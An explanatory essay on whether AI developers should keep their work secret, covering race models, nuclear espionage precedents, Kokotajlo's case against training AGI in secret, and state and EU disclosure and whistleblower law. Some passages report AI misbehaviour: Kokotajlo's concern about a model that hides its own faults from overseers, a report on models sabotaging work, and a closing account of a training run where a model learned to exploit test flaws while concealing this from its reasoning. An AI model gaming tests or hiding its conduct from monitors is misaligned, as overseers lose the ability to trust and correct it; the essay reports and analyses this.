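| What a developer could share | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Safety techniques and analyses of risk | Clearly good, if they don't reveal too much else |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because it can build trust |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, because society can prepare but the race may get worse |
| Methods and source code | Useful early on, risky near the end of the race |

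Even in the easiest case, sharing a safety technique can be difficult because the technique can also improve a product. RLHF makes models easier to steer, and it was one of the most commercially valuable insights of the past decade. A company that shares everything it knows about controlling its models may give away part of its lead.

Bostrom suggested that a developer could publish its methods early, when the information would spread anyway, and stop later. OpenAI, which he described as having openness built into its brand, did roughly that. But he pointed out that a developer that can stop publishing whenever it likes hasn't made a credible promise to share the benefits, and such a promise was one of the main reasons to want openness.

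### Aschenbrenner's guarded lead

The most forceful case for secrecy is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He expected AI to match human researchers within a few years and then to improve itself very quickly. He argued that a country with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months on safety during this rapid improvement, but that a country with a lead of one or two months would have no time for safety because a rival would be close behind.

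He thought American laboratories were wasting this margin. He estimated that their secret methods could soon be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power, yet thousands of people had access to the most important ones. He wanted security against the most capable states, which corresponds to RAND's highest level, and thought it would require government help.

He answered the objection that such security would slow research by saying that it is better to work at 90% of full speed and keep the results than to work at full speed and have rivals steal everything. No company would accept the delay unless its competitors did too, so all of them would have to. His argument is persuasive if the precautions slow research by only 10% and prevent theft, but he gave no evidence for the 10% figure. Extreme compartmentalisation could also slow the safety research that the lead was supposed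 to make time for.

"In the next 12-24 months," Aschenbrenner wrote, "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work. His forecast put the leak between June 2025 and June 2026, so people can now check it.

There is no clear public case from that period of a Chinese developer stealing a secret training method from an American frontier company. Linwei Ding's thefts from Google were earlier and concerned hardware and the software that runs it. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 collected Claude's answers, not its training methods. The lack of a public case does not show that the forecast was wrong, since a competent intelligence service would try to leave no evidence.

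Something like the outcome he feared happened sooner than he predicted. He had expected the next great advance to come from reinforcement learning. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, which relied heavily on that technique, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later. Stricter secrecy about the training recipe would not have stopped DeepSeek from finding ideas independently or from distilling American models.

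Aschenbrenner also predicted that American laboratories would pull years ahead if they kept their secrets, and that China would stay competitive if they didn't. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average. A steady leak of secrets could explain that gap, but so could a mixture of distillation and good Chinese research, so the gap can't show whether he was right about espionage. It does suggest that security alone would not have produced the one- or two-year lead he wanted.

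### Spies and the atomic bomb

Aschenbrenner's favourite precedent for secrecy is a measurement of graphite that the physicist Enrico Fermi made in 1940. Fermi found that graphite could be used to control a nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Leo Szilard begged him not to publish, and he reluctantly agreed. The next year Walther Bothe, a German physicist, measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it wouldn't work. With no American result to check his against, the German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner calls this a decisive wrong turn. Some historians doubt that it was, because another German physicist soon traced the problem to impurities, and the army still thought that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much.

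The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, kept its secrets from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of this precedent for people who work on AI policy, reports that spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material. The spies, who included the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, made up less than 0.1% of the project's staff. Two spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured the Soviets that it wasn't an American trick. The Soviet Union tested a copy of that bomb in August 1949.

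Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project. David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, so espionage saved two or three years. Michael Gordin argues that Soviet scientists checked the stolen information so laboriously that it may have saved them no time, though it greatly reduced their uncertainty. Holloway's estimate seems more plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. The Soviet scientists could use the material only because they were already very good, and China's AI researchers are also very good.

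Even a short gain may have mattered, since Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he believed that his new bomb would keep the Americans out. Hall, however, argued many years later that an American monopoly might have led to nuclear war, perhaps against China, and that the balance he helped to create was less dangerous. His claim can't be tested, but it draws attention to the power that a lead gives its owner over everyone else. The race models leave this out, because in them any success without an accident counts as safe.

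*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying on AI projects would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. Spying narrows the gap between the leader and its rivals, gives rivals information about each other's projects, and makes them more hostile. Hostility is the strongest argument for this conclusion because it increases the danger in all of these models, while a narrower gap or better information can reduce it.

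A reader of the study pointed out that combining the two kinds of secrecy would keep the leader from knowing that it is ahead, because no developer could see what the others were doing. A cautious developer would have to assume that its rivals were at least as far along, and so would invest as little in safety as it could. The Manhattan Project is again an example, since the US was racing against a German bomb that was nowhere near completion. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. A guarded lead is therefore useful for safety only if the leader knows roughly how large it is, which requires that at least one developer's capabilities not be entirely secret.

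### When a lead provokes an attack

In the race models, a laggard can respond only by working faster or less safely, but a government has other options. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a race for superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. It accepts, for the sake of argument, the assumption by Aschenbrenner and others that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.

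On that assumption, a leader can't win by improving its security. If rivals can spy on its project, they will keep pace. If they can't, they face permanent domination and may attack before the project is finished, perhaps by sabotaging or bombing data centres. Extreme security can make such an attack easier by concentrating the work in a few places.

The leader might avoid this by hiding the project's existence as well as its methods, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could hide such large data centres and their electricity use. Rivals might also hold back because they believe they can still win, but then the race is close and the leader no longer has the margin for safety that justified racing.

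The argument depends on how decisive the advantage would be and how clearly rivals could see it coming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, and that others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If either group is right, a rival has less reason to attack. But the paper adds that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each believe they would win a war. Secrecy about capabilities would make that mistake more likely.

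Katzke and Futerman's solution is an agreement not to build superintelligence. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative numbers, both countries get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* should do the same if

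10p > 2p + (1 − p), or p > 1/9

Inspections therefore wouldn't need to be very reliable, because they would only have to convince each country that there was at least an 11% chance the other was complying. But the result depends heavily on numbers that Katzke and Futerman made up. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be above 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, neither country would hold back.

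Inspection also conflicts with secrecy, because it has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying without revealing anything that would help a rival attack it or copy its work. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary civilian AI. That is doubtful while private companies develop the most advanced models in very large data centres that also serve ordinary customers. Satellite images of a data centre can't show which model is being trained inside.

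### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also offer to share some of its secrets if the laggard agrees to stop racing. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager analysed such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries give up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and nine have.

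In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard agrees to stop its research. In return, the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes. The leader gets a clear path to the most powerful technology, and the laggard gets useful knowledge without paying for the research. Accidents also become less likely, because only the leader is experimenting and it shares only what it has already tested.

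Paying the laggard to stay out would work less well than sharing knowledge with it. As the leader pulled further ahead, it would have less to fear from the laggard and would eventually stop paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would never agree. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring because any cheating large enough to matter would probably be visible.

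When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both sides cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, the laggard refuses because it would rather try to win, and if the gap is three or more, the leader refuses because it has no need to share. These gaps are units in a model, and nobody knows whether China's lag of about seven months would fall in the right range.

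The bargain requires some secrecy, because a laggard has no reason to make a deal if the leader publishes everything or if the laggard can steal what it wants. Both sides also need to know roughly how far apart they are. So developers would have to guard their methods, share them selectively and let others see how capable their systems were.

This bargain would be hard to apply to AI because useful and dangerous knowledge are so similar. A country can run a nuclear power station without learning everything it needs to build a bomb, although India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes. In AI, a better way to train a medical model may also be a better way to train a superintelligence. The leader would have to share discoveries that were valuable enough to keep the laggard out of the race but would not help it much if it changed its mind.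 Yet the bargain holds only while the laggard could credibly return to the race.

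## What secrecy hides from regulators, the public and a company's own staff

A secret lead can give a developer time to make its AI safe, but secrecy limits who can check the work. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) argues that this loss of scrutiny outweighs the benefit. He is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task, a more demanding definition than Aschenbrenner's.

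### The case against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo expects a company that builds AGI to hide it for months while using it to build something better. He guessed in 2025 that companies already took three to nine months to announce a new capability. With AGI they would have more reason to wait, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government shutdown. Employees would also be less likely to give the secret away, because a company whose AI does most of the research can tell far fewer people. By contrast, Google's projects Dragonfly (a censored search engine for China) and Maven (software for analysing military drone footage) became public in 2018, and staff protested against both.

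Perhaps a few dozen employees would then look for signs that the system had the wrong goals. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. The White House would hesitate to call in outside experts because any of them might leak. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They could at least do calculations from known physics, whereas no known laws predict which goals a model will acquire in training.

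Many faults are easy to notice because they make the system work badly. Kokotajlo is more worried about a fault that leads the system to stop people from noticing the fault. If the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers, a single fault like that could cause a catastrophe. He thinks the most likely outcome is that the small group wrongly believes its AI is safe. His probability estimates don't help much, since they add up to 95% and two are for categories that aren't in his list.

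An AI that did exactly what its makers wanted would still give those few people enormous power. They could use it to take over the government, or just to avoid a trial for risks they had taken earlier. Telling the president wouldn't necessarily protect the public, because a president who was already in on the secret might treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

Events in 2026 fit part of this forecast. Because OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the dates when their unreleased models found weaknesses in internet cryptography, outsiders can't tell how long the companies kept these abilities secret.

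### Why he changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful. He expected it to intensify the race, which someone careless or power-hungry might then win, and he thought the best protection was for good people to win first. He now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out through spying even if the American public doesn't, just as Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project when most of Congress didn't. And he now thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

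He had also thought of openness as a single scale, with total secrecy at one end and free weights at the other. He now wants the public to know what the best systems can do and how their makers justify the risks, while the weights stay locked up. His proposals include:

- a public leaderboard of a company's internal models, once they pass certain scores
- monitored API access for at least 10,000 outside researchers to every model the company still uses internally
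- a published safety case (a document that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough), which the company keeps up to date and opens to public comment
- freedom for employees to criticise the safety case in public without asking permission

He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the company's work.

### What openness would give away

A reader of the essay objected that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The reader argued that published scores and staff comments would show competitors which research directions work and help them raise money, and that competitors could distil any model they had access to. Another reader replied that people in the industry mostly know what is happening anyway, but that the public lacks a credible source, which makes it easy to dismiss reports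 of progress as hype.

Distillation is a serious problem for the plan to give 10,000 researchers access. If 100 of them used a model as heavily as Alibaba's disguised accounts did at their peak, they could collect 800,000 answers in under ten days, about as many examples as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into a smaller model. One reader suggested limiting how much each researcher could use the model and having people check about 0.1% of the transcripts. The limit would probably help more, because a distiller's individual requests usually look innocent. The company would also know who each researcher was, so copying would be riskier for a researcher than for someone with a fake account.

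The same access might help someone plan an attack. Companies don't give academics safeguard-free versions of their models, which one reader saw as a bad sign for the proposal. Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this harm. A public leaderboard would also show thieves which company to steal from, a risk similar to the one Gidney warned about with announcing secret quantum circuits.

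Openness could make the race less safe. Companies that spend heavily on security may also spend heavily on safety, so forcing every company to disclose might help reckless developers catch up with careful ones. Another reader doubted that publicity would spread power, because the government might take control of the project.

These objections are much stronger against giving out access than against publishing scores or a safety case. Rivals can't train a model on a score, though they can learn from it what is possible. A safety case might reveal some methods, but the company could remove those passages.

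### Secrets between colleagues

Compartmentalisation limits what both spies and honest employees on one team can learn. Suppose one team changes the rewards in a training run, and another, which reads the model's answers, notices that the model has become evasive. If neither can see the other's work, the second team can't trace the problem to its cause and the first may never hear about it.

If a company let a few safety staff see into every compartment, they would be the most valuable people for a foreign intelligence service to recruit. RAND's highest security level forbids such access.

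Measures that identify spies can also identify whistleblowers. If every copy of a document contains its own hidden mark, the mark may identify an employee who sends a copy to a regulator. Software that monitors staff for unusual behaviour could flag someone who is collecting evidence of a danger. Kokotajlo expects security teams to want AI to help them work out which employees might leak. A company can reduce the risk to whistleblowers by giving staff a reporting channel that its security team doesn't monitor, but a spy could try to misuse it.

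### What developers have to disclose

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models generally apply from 10²⁵ operations, and a code of practice describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta declined, so it has to show its compliance another way.

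| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only officials see | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The full framework, model reports and incident reports |
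| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What a company may remove from published documents | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

The Californian law, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a company that redacts information to describe the kind of information and explain why it was removed, as far as it safely can. The company must keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model helped someone make a weapon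 or escaped its developer's control. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company to which it applies.

SB 53 requires a public report only when a company makes a model available to others. A company that kept an AGI for its own use would not have to publish anything about it. The company would have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. If AI research had sped up as much as Kokotajlo expects, a three-month-old summary might describe a system the company had already replaced. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have made these risk assessments public. Late amendments made them confidential and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

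The law also doesn't require companies to tell the state about most thefts of a model's weights. Unauthorised access to the weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, so a spy merely copying them wouldn't qualify. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same gap, but the European code gives companies five days to report a serious security breach, including theft of the weights.

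*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government checks their claims. The checking looks like the weaker part, because SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power of its own to inspect a model or demand the full assessment behind a company's summary. California's public-records law doesn't apply to the summaries or to incident reports, because lawmakers thought releasing them could endanger the public. From January 2027 the office must report on incidents each year, without naming the companies.

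New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports and can add further requirements. The office must also approve any change to the three-month schedule, whereas in California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule itself.

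EU officials see more than officials in either state. Before a company puts one of the most capable models on the European market, it gives the EU's AI Office a report that describes the model's design and abilities and explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. Officials have to protect any trade secrets in the report. But the AI Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses only for research or development before putting them on the market, so a company might not have to report on a secret research model.

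The state laws could still change. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law on December 2, 2026. A year earlier, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. As first written, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have stopped states from adding new disclosure, audit and incident-reporting duties for AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than the new Congress.

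SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. This exception matters for Kokotajlo's scenario because such a contract might override the state's disclosure rules if the White House joined a secret project.

### Staff who report a danger

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. In June, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. An analysis for the California Assembly cites the letter's complaint that AI companies have only "weak obligations" to share what they know about the risks.

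Under SB 53, a developer may not use a contract to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The rule covers reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the duty to remind staff of their rights.

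These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the amendments also weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Compartmentalisation makes SB 53's protections less useful too, because an employee needs reasonable cause to believe there is a danger and may not be allowed to see the evidence.

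The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* points out, but New York's general labour law protects workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public health or safety. An EU directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and a confidentiality agreement can't remove that protection. The directive will do little, though, for the many frontier researchers who work in California under American contracts.

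The US trade-secret statute protects anyone in the country who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But building a dangerous AI system may not violate any law, in which case this protection doesn't apply.

### Telling a few outsiders

Developers can also disclose more to a few people who agree to keep it confidential. For the Zero Energy test, for example, AISI could use OpenAI's models with their safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do. But AISI couldn't learn from the test how OpenAI had trained the models or what its staff used them for.

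Under a confidentiality agreement, the non-profit METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training, but METR couldn't check those answers against the company's records. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. Readers can't tell whether they changed the conclusions.

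A law the Illinois governor signed on July 6 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the first with such a requirement. A developer must give the auditor the necessary material but can insist that the auditor read it on site, make no copies and sign a confidentiality agreement. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework and the law's procedures, so a company with a poor framework could pass.

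Reports on internal use are the hardest to judge from outside. The public can't read the summaries that California has required since January. The nearest public equivalent is Anthropic's October 2025 report on the risk of its models sabotaging work, including work inside the company, although customers also used those models. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version. METR read the full text and could object to the redactions, but it reviewed the company's written argument and couldn't search Anthropic's records for anything the report left out.

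All these arrangements add independent reviewers without giving rivals the developer's methods. They add far fewer than the 10,000 researchers Kokotajlo wants, and the developer still decides much of what the reviewers see.

### Publishing a finding without the method

Developers can share some safety findings publicly. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on October 13, 2026, describes a mistake in one of the company's training runs. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. Google used a penalty to discourage this, but accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning.

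The model then openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Employees who could read the model's reasoning but did not know about the penalty might have thought its behaviour had greatly improved.

The finding gives other developers a good reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and it does little to help a rival build a model better than Google's. Outsiders can test the general claim by training an open-weight model with a similar penalty. OpenAI researchers had reported a similar effect in March 2025, after deliberately penalising a model for thinking about cheating.

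Readers can't check Google's percentages, because repeating the run would require its model, training data and code. They also can't tell how many other accidents Google hasn't published. SB 53 would punish a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require a developer to publish every training mistake.
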